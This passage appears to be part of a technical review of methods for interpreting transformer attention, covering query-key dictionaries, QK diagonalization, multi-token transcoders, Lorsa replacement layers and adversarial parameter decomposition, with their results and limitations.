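The simplified head kept the distinction between odd and even depths, which is prominent in the queries and keys, but lost some of the finer information about depth. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of tokens between them, so whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth rules out half the candidates. When the simplified head made an error, it typically attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one.

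On more deeply nested strings, the original model got about 75 percent right. A version with eight dimensions did worse, especially at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range. A direction that distinguishes depth 11 from depth 12 may hardly vary in strings no deeper than 10, so a projection fitted to those strings would discard it.

A third simplification, which used no data, gave all the attention to the highest-scoring key. It matched the original model except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most weight but spread too much over the others.

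Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on four-layer models trained on Java to predict the next character of code, simplifying one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference. The gap was largest for a head that appears to perform induction. When that head was reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the model's predictions within repeated words matched the original's 75 percent of the time on Java and as little as 61 percent on another language.

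The gap does not always appear. For a model trained to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the simplified version held up on new combinations with the verb "jump" and did slightly worse on longer sequences. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are not estimates for a large language model. But in larger models too, a good fit on one set of texts may be little evidence of a good fit on another.

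The small models that Li and colleagues trained are a partial counterpoint. Their attention patterns predicted how they would treat unfamiliar strings, even where the models did not depend on those patterns. A crude description of a mechanism can therefore predict behaviour on new data without being a good replacement for the mechanism.

Friedman and colleagues keep the directions that vary most, whether or not they affect attention. Lee and colleagues instead use contrastive covariances to keep the directions that distinguish matching pairs from non-matching ones. Their directions still depend on the examples used, and the 99 percent cutoff still discards weak directions that might matter for other examples.

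The 2026 method has not been put through the earlier test. Lee and colleagues used new items in their order experiment, so those directions aren't tied to particular words. But they kept the prompts in the same form, and they swapped parts of keys instead of running the model with only the recovered subspaces. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models develop during training, recommends testing on data where the proposed mechanism would still work but shortcuts that could imitate it would fail.

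Prompts that put the question before the list are an obvious first test for the category directions. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that copying queries between prompts works poorly when the question comes first. In that order, the model can mark each item as a match while reading it, so the keys may carry a general "this is one of them" signal instead of the category. Directions fitted to lists with the question at the end could miss that signal completely.

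## Learning sparse dictionaries for queries and keys

Contrastive covariances find only the properties that someone thought to look for. SAEs trained on the residual stream avoid this limitation, but their features describe everything stored at a position, and a given head may not use most of it. Since 2024, researchers have also tried to learn features directly from the comparisons a head makes between queries and keys, so that each feature would stand for something the head matches.

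### What an ordinary autoencoder would learn

A query affects attention only through its dot products with keys. The obvious approach, training one SAE on a head's query vectors and another on its key vectors, instead rewards accurate reconstruction of the vectors themselves.

Suppose queries have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 across tokens. If every key has the same first coordinate, the first coordinate of a query adds the same amount to all of that query's scores and cancels in the softmax, so only the second affects where the head attends. Yet an SAE that reproduced only the first coordinate would capture 100/101, or about 99 percent, of the variance in the queries.

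The softmax also makes differences among low scores nearly irrelevant. If the best key scores 10, a key that scores 9 gets 27 percent of the two keys' combined weight. A key that scores 0 gets only 0.005 percent when compared with the best key in the same way, and lowering its score to −10 changes almost nothing. An SAE's training objective does not favor accuracy on the key that scores 9 over accuracy on the key that scores 0.

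In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compared SAEs with dictionaries built from labelled examples and found a related problem on the task with John and Mary. When two relevant properties shared an activation vector, SAEs trained on the task tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. This could well affect queries, because one Name Mover head's queries encode both names and their order.

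Even two perfect dictionaries would leave a question open, which is which query features interact with which key features.

### Training on the attention pattern

A 2024 project on GPT-2 Small tackled both problems, and Kamath and colleagues discuss it among the forerunners of QK attribution. For each layer, the researchers trained one network for queries and one for keys. Each network reads the residual stream, activates a few features from a dictionary of 2,400, and uses them to produce the queries or keys of all 12 heads. The main aim in training is to reproduce the attention pattern. Leaving out the relative weights of the terms, the loss is

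loss = D(A, A[q̂, k̂]) + D(A, A[q̂, k]) + D(A, A[q, k̂]) + sparsity penalty

Here q and k are the true queries and keys, q̂ and k̂ are the learned ones, and A[q̂, k̂] is the attention pattern the learned ones produce. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of weights is from another. The second and third terms each pair learned queries or keys with the true version of the other. They stabilise early training and prevent the dictionaries from learning rotated versions of the queries and keys, since rotating both together would leave every score unchanged. The penalty sums the square roots of the activations, which favours a few strong features over many weak ones. For example, four activations of 1 give a penalty of 4, while a single activation of 4 gives a penalty of 2.

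A second stage selects the pairs that matter. For each head, the learned directions give a table M, whose entry M_pq is the score that query feature p and key feature q produce together when both have an activation of 1. The largest entries are a poor guide, because the two features may only ever be weakly active or may never occur in the same text. A model might even place two directions close together precisely because they never meet. The researchers therefore multiplied every entry by an adjustable mask value m_pq, which started at 1:

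s_ij = sum over p and q of f_p m_pq M_pq g_q

leaving out the constants. As before, f_p and g_q are the activations of the two features. Training then pushed the mask values towards zero wherever this did not spoil the pattern.

The researchers did this for the third, seventh and eleventh layers. Only 14 to 20 features were active at a time on each side. The mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of the 69 million possible combinations of query feature, key feature and head. Much of that reduction came from the 80 to 95 percent of features that were never active. Among the features that were active, the mask still removed 80 to 90 percent of the pairs.

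Depending on the layer, 144 to 270 query features and 256 to 524 key features stayed in use. These numbers held fairly steady when the researchers changed the dictionary size and the learning rate. The QK circuits of a layer may need only that many features. But training did not include a step to revive dead features, so the low counts could also be the result of imperfect training.

Putting the reconstructed patterns back into GPT-2 recovered almost all of the performance that the model loses when its patterns are ablated. This is a lenient test, because ablating the patterns does relatively little damage.

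When the researchers trained dictionaries the ordinary way, to reproduce the query and key vectors themselves, they needed about 16,000 features to get similarly good patterns, nearly seven times as many. They spent little time on this comparison, and the ordinary method could probably do better. Still, a gap this large supports the idea that much of what queries and keys contain has no effect on attention.

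### Several reasons to attend to a name

On the John and Mary task, the same pair of features was the most active in both of the eleventh-layer heads the researchers examined, a Name Mover and the head that suppresses repeated words. The key feature responds to names, and the query feature responds where a name would fit next, such as after a preposition in a passage about several people. The two heads have opposite effects on the names they attend to, so the difference must come from their OV circuits.

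This pair explains why the heads attend to names. Since "Mary" and "John" are both names, other pairs must explain why a Name Mover attends more to "Mary" than to "John".

Another query feature, active on titles that a name should follow, also interacts strongly with the names feature. The Name Mover attends to names more strongly when some query features are active than when others are. The researchers suggest that GPT-2's apparently redundant Name Movers may partly divide the work, each moving names in some contexts and doing something else in others.

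Many of the randomly chosen pairs were opaque, but some also made sense. One connects a month to an earlier number that could be the day. Another connects invitations to "subscribe" or "follow" with earlier text about social media.

Pairing query features with key features sometimes explained a feature that made no sense by itself. For example, one query feature was active on a large share of tokens with no visible theme. In several heads, one of its strongest partners was a key feature active only on the beginning-of-text marker. The query feature therefore seems to switch those heads off by sending their attention to the first position.

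The method may be hard to scale because the mask begins with every possible pair of features. Two dictionaries of 10 million features each, the size Luger and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, would give 100 trillion pairs per head.

### One partner for each feature

In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described preliminary work on a method that fixes the pairs in advance. In QK diagonalization, the n-th query feature can interact only with the n-th key feature. If a_n(i) and b_n(j) are their activations at the two positions, the reconstructed score is

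ŝ_ij = sum over n of a_n(i) b_n(j)

and a softmax turns the scores into a pattern. In a table with a row for each query feature and a column for each key feature, only the diagonal would have entries. Ten thousand features on each side then make 10,000 pairs instead of 100 million.

Kamath and colleagues later found two matches on the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt. Both have this form, so two diagonal features would cover them.

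Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstructed attention pattern and the model's own. It also penalises feature activity on the query side, feature activity on the key side, and the product of the two. A further penalty discourages features from becoming permanently inactive.

A diagonal sum is easy to find if any number of terms may be active. Singular value decomposition gives an exact one, apart from rotary embeddings, with at most d_head terms. Learned features improve on this only if far fewer than d_head are active at a time, and Jermyn and colleagues made this one of their two criteria. The other was a normalised squared error of about 0.25 or less, where 0 is a perfect match.

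In the simplest version, every feature has rank one, so a_n(i) and b_n(j) are single numbers. In the higher-rank version, they are short vectors, and the feature contributes their dot product. For example, a single rank-two feature could capture the comparison between character count and line width at any width, while rank-one features would have to split it into ranges.

### About a thousand induction features

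Jermyn and colleagues struggled to find any rank-one setup that met both criteria. They tried single heads, and whole layers in which a feature could read from several heads and contribute to the patterns of several. They also tried predicting the patterns directly, without a softmax.

In almost every variation, roughly 1,000 features performed induction, and ablating all the others barely changed the error. A larger dictionary did not help, whereas an SAE with more features normally reconstructs its input better for the same number of active features.

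The induction features were usually easy to interpret, and many went beyond matching identical tokens. Some matched surnames, some syllables in words beginning with C or K, and others words for directions.

Induction suits the method unusually well. In a July 2025 note, Anthropic describes the QK circuit of an induction head as roughly diagonal, since each query feature matches its own key feature. The note also suggests a second set of matches, in which a query whose previous token is Y matches a key with Y two tokens before it. It is less clear whether other kinds of attention divide into pairs this neatly.

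The leftover features were usually dead or very rarely active in experiments with a single head. In experiments with several heads and no restriction on the sign of a feature's contribution, they stayed active but cancelled each other out, because half raised the scores and half lowered them.

### Bad training or the wrong kind of feature

Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a reasonable number of rank-one features cannot reproduce attention patterns faithfully. The other explanation they consider is that something was wrong with the training.

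The failure of larger dictionaries fits their suspicion. If a behaviour takes 20 comparisons at once, 20 rank-one features have to be active together, however many the dictionary contains. The cancelling features are harder to explain this way. Removing a set of features that cancel would leave the pattern unchanged and reduce the sparsity penalties, so training had apparently not found the best solution even for its own objective. The penalty against silent features may have kept useless ones active.

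The 2024 project reconstructed patterns well, but it is not a clear counterexample. With 14 to 20 active features on each side, there are 196 to 400 pairs at any two positions. If the mask keeps 10 to 20 percent of them, 20 to 80 remain, compared with 64 dimensions in a GPT-2 head. This estimate is rough because the surviving pairs may occur together more or less often than average, but it suggests that the project's explanation of a single score may not have been much shorter than a singular value decomposition.

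The subspaces found in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* don't settle this question either. A nine- or ten-dimensional subspace for an item's identity could hold one high-rank comparison or many rank-one matches, one for each item.

Part of the difficulty may come from tokens where nothing matches. In experiments with a small artificial model, Franco and colleagues found that a few singular directions account for relative attention only when the features that the head detects are present. An explanation of one strong match can leave out the cases where those features are absent, but QK diagonalization has to reproduce the whole attention pattern.

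A model with known answers could help separate the two explanations, and a suitable kind already exists. In *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch with sparse queries and keys to make attention faster. Each query and key keeps only its k largest coordinates and sets the others to zero. A coordinate contributes to the score only if it is nonzero in both the query and the key, so every comparison is rank one and diagonal by design.

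| Model | Coordinates kept | Average overlap if choices are evenly spread | Perplexity, sparse | Perplexity, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 8 of 64 | 1 | 18.27 | 17.29 |
| GPT-2, 350 million parameters | 8 of 64 | 1 | 16.78 | 15.03 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 16 of 128 | 2 | 4.81 | 4.66 |

The average overlap is k²/d_head coordinates, and pairs of tokens that match may share more. Across the three cases, perplexity rose by 3 to 12 percent, whereas halving the length of the queries and keys raised it by 21 to 32 percent. Language models can therefore do fairly well with very few rank-one comparisons per score. An ordinary model may still work differently, since nothing in its training encourages it to use so few. Xie and colleagues judge their models by speed and accuracy, so it is still unclear whether a person could interpret the coordinates.

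If QK diagonalization could not recover the comparisons in one of these models, the problem would lie in the training procedure. If it succeeded there but still failed on ordinary heads, the case for higher-rank features would be much stronger. A fair test of those features would count active dimensions. A rank-four feature makes four comparisons, so the test should compare ten rank-four features with forty rank-one features.

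### What became of the approach

After the rank-one results, Jermyn and colleagues turned to higher-rank features, but Anthropic's later papers on attention, from July 2025 and May 2026, report no results from these features. In the July 2025 paper, Kamath and colleagues went back to ordinary SAEs on the residual stream and listed the feature pairs behind each score. They call this "somewhat brute force", but it needs no new dictionary for queries and keys, and it gave usable explanations for the prompts they chose.

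In the second, Luger and colleagues write that they do not know how to do for an attention layer what transcoders do for an MLP layer. They still suspect that sums of rank-one heads, whose QK and OV circuits are both rank-one, cannot approximate every real head. They expect a successful decomposition to turn the line-width head's three behaviours into three features and the answer-selection head into a single high-rank feature. That high-rank feature would still be hard to describe.

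These decomposition methods simplify what heads write more than how heads select positions to attend to. Multi-token transcoders reuse the model's own attention patterns, and the method in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) learns new QK circuits without reducing their rank.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, another recent paper, also relies on dictionaries trained in the ordinary way. It uses a model's weights to calculate how strongly each pair of SAE features would interact in a head. The results are much like the table M before masking, so a large value again shows only what would happen if both features were active.

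*S³-Attention* (2026) trains an SAE on a layer's keys and applies the same SAE to its queries, to help models retrieve relevant passages from long texts. Each feature has the same number in queries and keys, so matches are easy to look up. But the SAE is still trained to reconstruct keys accurately, including any details that don't affect attention. A shared dictionary is also a poor fit for heads that match unlike things. In the head that attends to the odd one out, a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities, so the features they share would indicate where the head does not attend.

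## Replacing a whole attention layer with simpler units

A transcoder replaces an MLP layer. Several groups have tried to build an equivalent for attention layers, using a large set of simple units that together reproduce what a layer's heads write to the residual stream. Only a few of these units are active at any position. The designs differ most in where their attention patterns come from.

| Design | Source of its attention patterns |
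|---|---|
| Autoencoder on attention outputs | The model's own, already applied |
| Multi-token transcoder | Weighted mixtures of the model's own |
| Attention replacement layer | New query-key weights for every unit |
| Lorsa | New query-key weights, each set shared by a group of units |

If a replacement layer reuses the original model's attention patterns, it can't explain them. One that computes its own patterns has query-key weights to examine, but those weights may work differently from the model's.

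### Reading the output after the heads have attended

The simplest design is an SAE trained on an attention layer's output, like those that Kissane and colleagues used to survey GPT-2's heads. The output is a sum over heads and positions, so the input to a feature with reading direction r splits the same way:

input at i = sum over heads and positions j of A_ij r^T W_OV x_j

Each term is one head's contribution from one token. The weight A_ij is taken as given, as in a graph with frozen attention.

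Jermyn and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs built with cross-layer transcoders. The added features show the layer and position at which attention acted, which ordinary edges in those graphs don't show. The team found this only moderately useful, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. The heads that contribute to a feature also vary from prompt to prompt, so a feature isn't tied to particular heads whose weights one could study.

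### Mixing the model's own patterns

A multi-token transcoder learns what to move and how to move it together. An encoder finds the active features at each earlier position. The transcoder then carries each feature forward with an attention pattern of its own, and a decoder writes a fixed direction where the feature arrives. For feature n, the pattern is

B_ij = sum over heads h of c_nh A_ij^h, plus c_n0 if i = j

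The c's are learned and stay the same for every text. The last term lets a feature remain at its own position, so the transcoder can also imitate computation that involves no other token.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many of the features had clean patterns. One attends to whatever is out of place, such as the 2s in a list of mostly 1s or the first break in a repeating pattern of code. Induction features drew mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical c's.

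Some features give a positive weight to the current token and a negative weight to the one before. If such a feature is active at both positions, the two contributions cancel, so the feature responds mostly where something begins. Jermyn and colleagues compare this to edge detection in images but aren't sure what the model uses it for. A single softmax head can't have this pattern because its attention weights are never negative.

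The transcoder doesn't explain how a head finds the 2s among the 1s, because the original heads make that comparison and the transcoder only mixes their results.

### Binding each feature to one head

Jermyn and colleagues also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

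They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, but later work disputes that interpretation. Mixing heads could help even if the behaviour of interest comes from one head. If that head does several jobs, subtracting some of another head's pattern might remove the attention that belongs to the other jobs.

The researchers also tested whether features need to be trained together with the decoder that moves them. They first trained an encoder only to describe the residual stream, as an ordinary SAE does, and then trained a single-head decoder to move its features. This method usually performed about as well as the single-head transcoder or substantially worse. It did somewhat better only when very few features were active and the error was high. Its features were also harder to interpret. These results count a little against explaining attention with residual-stream SAEs, which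 the same group later did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A single layer may also be too small a unit. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of two layers with clear induction heads, first separately and then together. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features for the same error.

### An attention layer with many more heads

Before the transcoders, the same team had tried a more ambitious method, the attention replacement layer. This is a new attention layer with many more heads than the original, trained to produce the same output from the same input. Each new head has its own query-key weights and is meant to perform one behaviour.

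Something has to push the new heads towards being simple without breaking up behaviours that belong together. Jermyn and colleagues settled on a penalty for each head of the form

(N(W_QK) × N(W_OV))^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

where N is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Consider two unrelated rules of the "keep … in mind" kind, each needing one comparison and one output direction. Then consider a small copying behaviour that uses two comparisons to choose a token and carries two directions of information from it. With every singular value equal to 1 and β = 0.75, the penalties are:

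| Behaviour | In one head | Split over two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated rules | (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.83 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One copying behaviour | (2 × 2)^0.75 = 2.83 | 2 × (2 × 1)^0.75 = 3.36 |

Splitting the unrelated rules lowers the penalty, but splitting the copying behaviour raises it, because each half still needs both comparisons to find the token. At β = 1/2, separating the rules no longer lowers the penalty, and at β = 1, dividing the copying no longer raises it.

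Some heads implemented individual rules and others appeared to perform induction, but the results stayed messy. The researchers' best guess is that they had not optimised the training well. They struggled to scale the layer efficiently to many heads, and they had no clear measure for choosing among the many possible loss functions and settings. They think the approach could probably be made to work, though not easily. They turned to narrower experiments, including the multi-token transcoders and QK diagonalization.

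### How Lorsa works

In April 2025, OpenMOSS, a research team based at Fudan University, introduced low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. It too is a new attention layer with many more heads. To avoid confusion with the model's own heads, call them units. A unit works as follows:

1. Query-key weights and a softmax give an attention pattern A_ij, computed from the residual stream in the usual way.
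2. The unit reads each earlier position along one direction v, which gives a single number per position, v · x_j.
3. It averages these numbers using its pattern: z_i = sum over j of A_ij (v · x_j).
4. At each position, only the K units with the largest z stay active.
5. Each active unit writes z_i times a fixed direction o to the residual stream.

Every unit's OV circuit therefore has rank one. The team would have preferred rank-one QK circuits too, but performance fell sharply when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Instead, groups of units share full-size QK weights.

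Lorsa can use high-rank QK circuits without adding parameters because its units share them. In Pythia-160M, 64 units share one 64-dimensional QK circuit, which takes no more parameters than giving each unit its own rank-one comparison. With the same number of parameters, the shared high-rank circuits did much better. This agrees with Jermyn and colleagues' failure to reconstruct attention patterns from rank-one pairs, although Lorsa's success is measured on the layer's output, not its patterns.

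| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |

Lorsa has hundreds of times as many units as the original layer has heads, but only eight times as many attention patterns, because groups of units share a QK circuit. The team acknowledges that each group is almost an ordinary attention head with a sparsity rule on its outputs. It treats the members as separate because they often have related but distinct functions, though some groups have no clear theme.

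### Fit and readability

Training on 800 million tokens minimises the mean squared difference between Lorsa's output and the original layer's. This objective does not include the model's attention patterns.

In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3 percent of the output's variance unexplained when its query-key weights started from random values, 11.2 percent when they started as copies of the model's own weights and could change during training, and 12.4 percent when the copies stayed fixed. An SAE usually has a lower error, as expected, since its input is the same output it has to reproduce.

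To judge readability, the team had GPT-4o describe each unit from its strongest examples, then predict how active the unit is at each token of other text and, separately, which earlier tokens contribute. Testing both kinds of prediction on each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers gave 24 comparisons with SAEs of the same size. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. So units with their own attention patterns are about as easy to describe as SAE features. The scores don't measure whether anyone can explain why a unit attends to the tokens it does.

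Most of Lorsa's units were never active, a problem it shares with SAEs on attention outputs. The OpenMOSS team, on the page for its software package *Llamascopium*, attributes dead features in this setting mainly to attention outputs occupying only a small subspace of the residual stream. It has since proposed initializing the dictionary within that subspace.

### Copying "you" and adding 36 to 62

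One Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you". If "thank you" appeared earlier, the unit attends from a new "thank" back to that "you" and promotes "you" as the next token. To find which features the attention pattern depends on, researchers removed SAE features one at a time from the queries or the keys and measured how far the attention shifted. On the query side, the pattern depends mainly on features indicating that the current token is "thank", "with", "do" or another word that often precedes "you". On the key side, it depends on features indicating that the previous token is one of those words and that the current token is "you".

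Two of the model's induction heads contribute almost equally to this unit. The team estimated such contributions for every unit in Pythia-160M and counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90 percent of each unit's output. It took one head for about half the units, two for about a quarter, and three or more for the rest.

The conference version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* adds induction units that match characters instead of whole tokens.

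In Llama-3.1-8B, six units carry the two numbers in "36+62=" to the final position. Each responds to a rough property of one number:

| Number | What the three units respond to |
|---|---|
| First (36) | Between 27 and 43; last digit 4 to 6; last digit 6 to 8 |
| Second (62) | Last digit 2; between 55 and 99; between 38 and 63 |

Only 36 meets all three conditions for the first number, since its last digit must be 6. The overlapping ranges put the second number between 55 and 63, where only 62 ends in 2. Together the units deliver both numbers exactly, though no single unit identifies either one.

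This account explains well what the units carry, but it is weaker on how they select it. For example, in subtraction, the unit for second numbers ending in 2 responds when the smaller of the two numbers ends in 2. The team's catalogue doesn't explain how the smaller number is picked out.

### Replacing every layer

If Lorsa replaces the attention layers and transcoders replace the MLP layers, the residual stream becomes a sum of token embeddings, sparse unit outputs and errors. Each attention score is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of these parts, so the units serve as the features that explain attention in later layers.

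OpenMOSS first tried this on a two-layer model, using the tracing procedure of Ge and colleagues. The graph recovered the standard induction circuit, but the model could do little that was more interesting. In the larger models, early attempts to find Lorsa units that feed the queries or keys of other units failed. This was a serious gap, because explaining attention usually requires finding what an earlier layer wrote.

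OpenMOSS announced what it calls complete replacement models in February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B, with about 16,000 Lorsa units per layer and 64 active at a time. Attention units appear as nodes beside the transcoder features. Unlike a frozen graph, these graphs let the reader select an attention unit and see which pairs of query-side and key-side features contribute most to its attention, and which features on either side contribute most when all their pairings are added up.

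Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced the tool in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* and illustrated it with the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Frozen graphs had already found the step through Texas on that prompt. The new graph adds the attention units that move information, but Lin and colleagues don't interpret the feature pairs behind them. The Aunt Sally or multiple-choice prompt would be a harder test, because most of what needs explaining there is how the model chooses where to attend.

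They also give no figure for completeness or faithfulness. One common measure of completeness is the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the share of influence from the input tokens to the predicted token that passes only through non-error nodes. A high score is harder to reach for a complete replacement model than for a frozen graph, because frozen attention is exact on the prompt and adds no error, while every Lorsa layer leaves some of its output unexplained. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block, so errors can enter at 56 places.

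Even a high replacement score wouldn't show that the replacement works by itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) counts the score as a measure of reconstruction, along with the error on each layer's output. Neither measures how well the whole replacement, with no corrections added, matches the original model's predictions. In the small model that Ameisen and colleagues tested, replacing the MLP layers alone changed the top prediction on about half of prompts, and replacing the attention layers as well could easily make the agreement worse.

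### Behaviours in many pieces

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues reviewed attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa, all of which give each unit a single output direction. They see the appeal of this design, since a head that performs several functions writes each result in a different direction, and a behaviour spread over several heads still produces one combined result. Single-direction units could in principle handle both cases.

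Their objection concerns behaviours that need many output directions. Units with a single output direction have to divide induction by what is copied, as the hundreds of induction features found by Kissane and colleagues do. The same applies to succession, where a model continues "Monday" with "Tuesday" and 1 with 2. Lorsa's catalogue for Pythia-160M has separate induction units for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. In Qwen3-1.7B, Neuronpedia's automatic label for one late-layer unit describes it as going from "from" to "from". A list of thousands of such units would be accurate but would make the short rule behind them hard to see.

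Researchers could try to group related units back together. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their multi-token features by the heads they use, and the groups made sense, with one for induction, another for delimiters and another for code. But the sizes of the groups followed a smooth power law, with no gap between narrow behaviours and broad ones, so any boundary between behaviours would be partly a matter of choice. Lorsa's shared QK circuits are another natural way to group units, but some of those groups have no common theme, so this can't be a complete solution.

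Luger and colleagues also point out that the query-key side of all these methods remains high-rank. A Lorsa query-key circuit has as many dimensions as the head it replaces, so its attention scores are no easier to explain in that respect. OpenMOSS had acknowledged much of this a year earlier, calling the shared, high-dimensional circuits a significant limitation. It also suggested that some behaviours may need them. An induction head, for example, has to match many different previous tokens.

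The lists of feature pairs in complete replacement models make individual scores readable but don't lower the rank. They also have the weakness that Luger and colleagues found with the years after 1986, where sensible explanations of single examples gave no rule for new ones. Luger and colleagues want these methods tried on a few early-layer heads that people already understand. The line-width head would be a good candidate, since a successful replacement should separate its three behaviours and stop attending at 1987.

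### The same output for different reasons

Lorsa is trained to reproduce the attention layer's output, regardless of how its units compute it. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two mentions of a name, and both have the same value vector. A replacement that puts all its weight on the first mention produces the same output, but it can't be used to explain why the original head attended to the second.

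Even identical patterns could have different causes. If two features nearly always occur together in the training text, a replacement can rely on either. Testing it on unfamiliar text would expose some of these cases but perhaps not all. In an online discussion of replacement models, Georg Lange gives the example of two models that multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. No choice of numbers would reveal the difference.

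In the experiment with different starting weights, Lorsa fitted the layer's output slightly better with query-key weights it had learned than with the model's own. OpenMOSS concludes that Lorsa learns information that the original weights don't capture. This is a concern for anyone trying to explain the model's attention, because the better fit comes from patterns the model never computed.

Replacement units can explain a layer correctly even if their attention patterns differ from the model's. When one head does three jobs, all three compete in the same softmax. Units that separated the jobs correctly would have three softmaxes, so their patterns would differ from the head's. Comparing patterns alone therefore can't settle whether the units attend to tokens for the same reasons as the model.

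Luger and colleagues expect the right units to look roughly like attention heads, partly because an arbitrary decomposition may not reflect how the model works. Lorsa's units resemble heads more than multi-token features do, since each has an ordinary softmax pattern. But Lorsa keeps only the K most active of its thousands of units at each position, and the original layer has no such selection step.

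In the documentation page *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, OpenMOSS now strongly recommends starting from the model's own attention weights. Its example for Qwen3-1.7B uses 16 QK circuits, as many as the layer has heads, each shared by 4,096 units. This setup should keep the new attention patterns closer to the original ones, at least early in training. It also leaves fewer ways to separate the functions of a single head, because all the units that share a QK circuit attend to the same places.

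Interventions would more directly test the replacement's explanation of why heads attend where they do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* requires that a change to the replacement have the same effect as the same change to the original. For attention, one could reduce a feature that explains attention to "Sally" in the replacement, on only the query or key side, and check whether the original model's heads attend less to "Sally".

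## Splitting the query and key weights into parts that span heads

A replacement layer such as Lorsa may match an attention layer's output while computing its attention pattern differently. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals. In April 2026, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, applied it to all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model. Their paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describes pieces that each act in several attention heads.

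The model has four layers with six heads each. A part of the query weights can span heads because each layer's W_Q is a single matrix that produces the queries of all six heads, stacked into one vector of 768 numbers. Each part reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction in the stacked vector, which can have nonzero entries for every head. Franco and colleagues instead apply singular value decomposition to each head's W_QK separately.

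### Pieces that add up to the original weights

Each piece has rank one, so a weight matrix becomes

W = (sum over c of a_c r_c^T) + remainder

where r_c is the direction that piece c reads and a_c is the direction it writes. Training keeps the remainder small. The pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows.

Infinitely many sets of pieces satisfy this equation. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which the model needs only a few pieces at any token. They train a second network to assign each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at each token, based on the model's activations. Removing all or part of a piece with importance 0 should leave the model's predictions unchanged. During training, they multiply each piece by a number between its importance and 1, so pieces with importance 1 stay intact. They then run the model with the altered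 weights and penalise any change in its predictions. They also penalise high importances, and add a further penalty for pieces that are important very often, to discourage combining unrelated computations in one piece.

The researchers have to choose the multipliers carefully. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score for a word and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so if the test always removed every unimportant piece together, both pieces could pass with an importance of 0, even though removing just one shifts the score by 5. Worse, a decomposition could pass the same test with one made-up piece for every training text, each reproducing the model's output on its own text, and this would reveal nothing about the model. To rule out such cases, the researchers choose some multipliers at random and use an adversary to search for others that damage the output most. They call the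 method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were used, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The number used hardly changed when the researchers varied the number available eightfold, whereas transcoders trained on the same model used more features as their dictionaries grew. This is encouraging for work on attention, because a feature dictionary can split one comparison into many pairs of features, as it did with Haiku's comparison of character count and line width.

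The fit is far from perfect. The original model's average prediction loss is 2.71, and using all the pieces without the remainder gives 2.72. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raises the loss to 2.94, about what the model had after 12 percent of its training. The adversary does much more damage by choosing which supposedly unimportant pieces to remove. Its removals change the predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, so some of these pieces matter a great deal in combination.

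Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every possible adversary. Suppose 1,000 unused pieces each push a score up or down by 0.01. Together they nearly cancel, but an adversary that removes only the pieces pushing down shifts the score by about 5. In the tests, the adversary has to use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it can't tailor them to each one. Bushnaq and colleagues still don't know how much robustness is enough.

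### Attention scores as a sum over pairs of pieces

Let piece c of W_Q read direction r_c and write a_c, and let piece m of W_K read t_m and write b_m. A superscript h picks out the part that belongs to head h, and R_d is the RoPE rotation for a key d tokens back. Leaving out the remainders, the head's query-key matrix at that distance is

W_QK for head h = sum over c and m of r_c (a_c^h · R_d b_m^h) t_m^T

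The score is then, apart from the scaling factor,

s_ij = sum over c and m of (r_c · x_i) (a_c^h · R_d b_m^h) (t_m · x_j)

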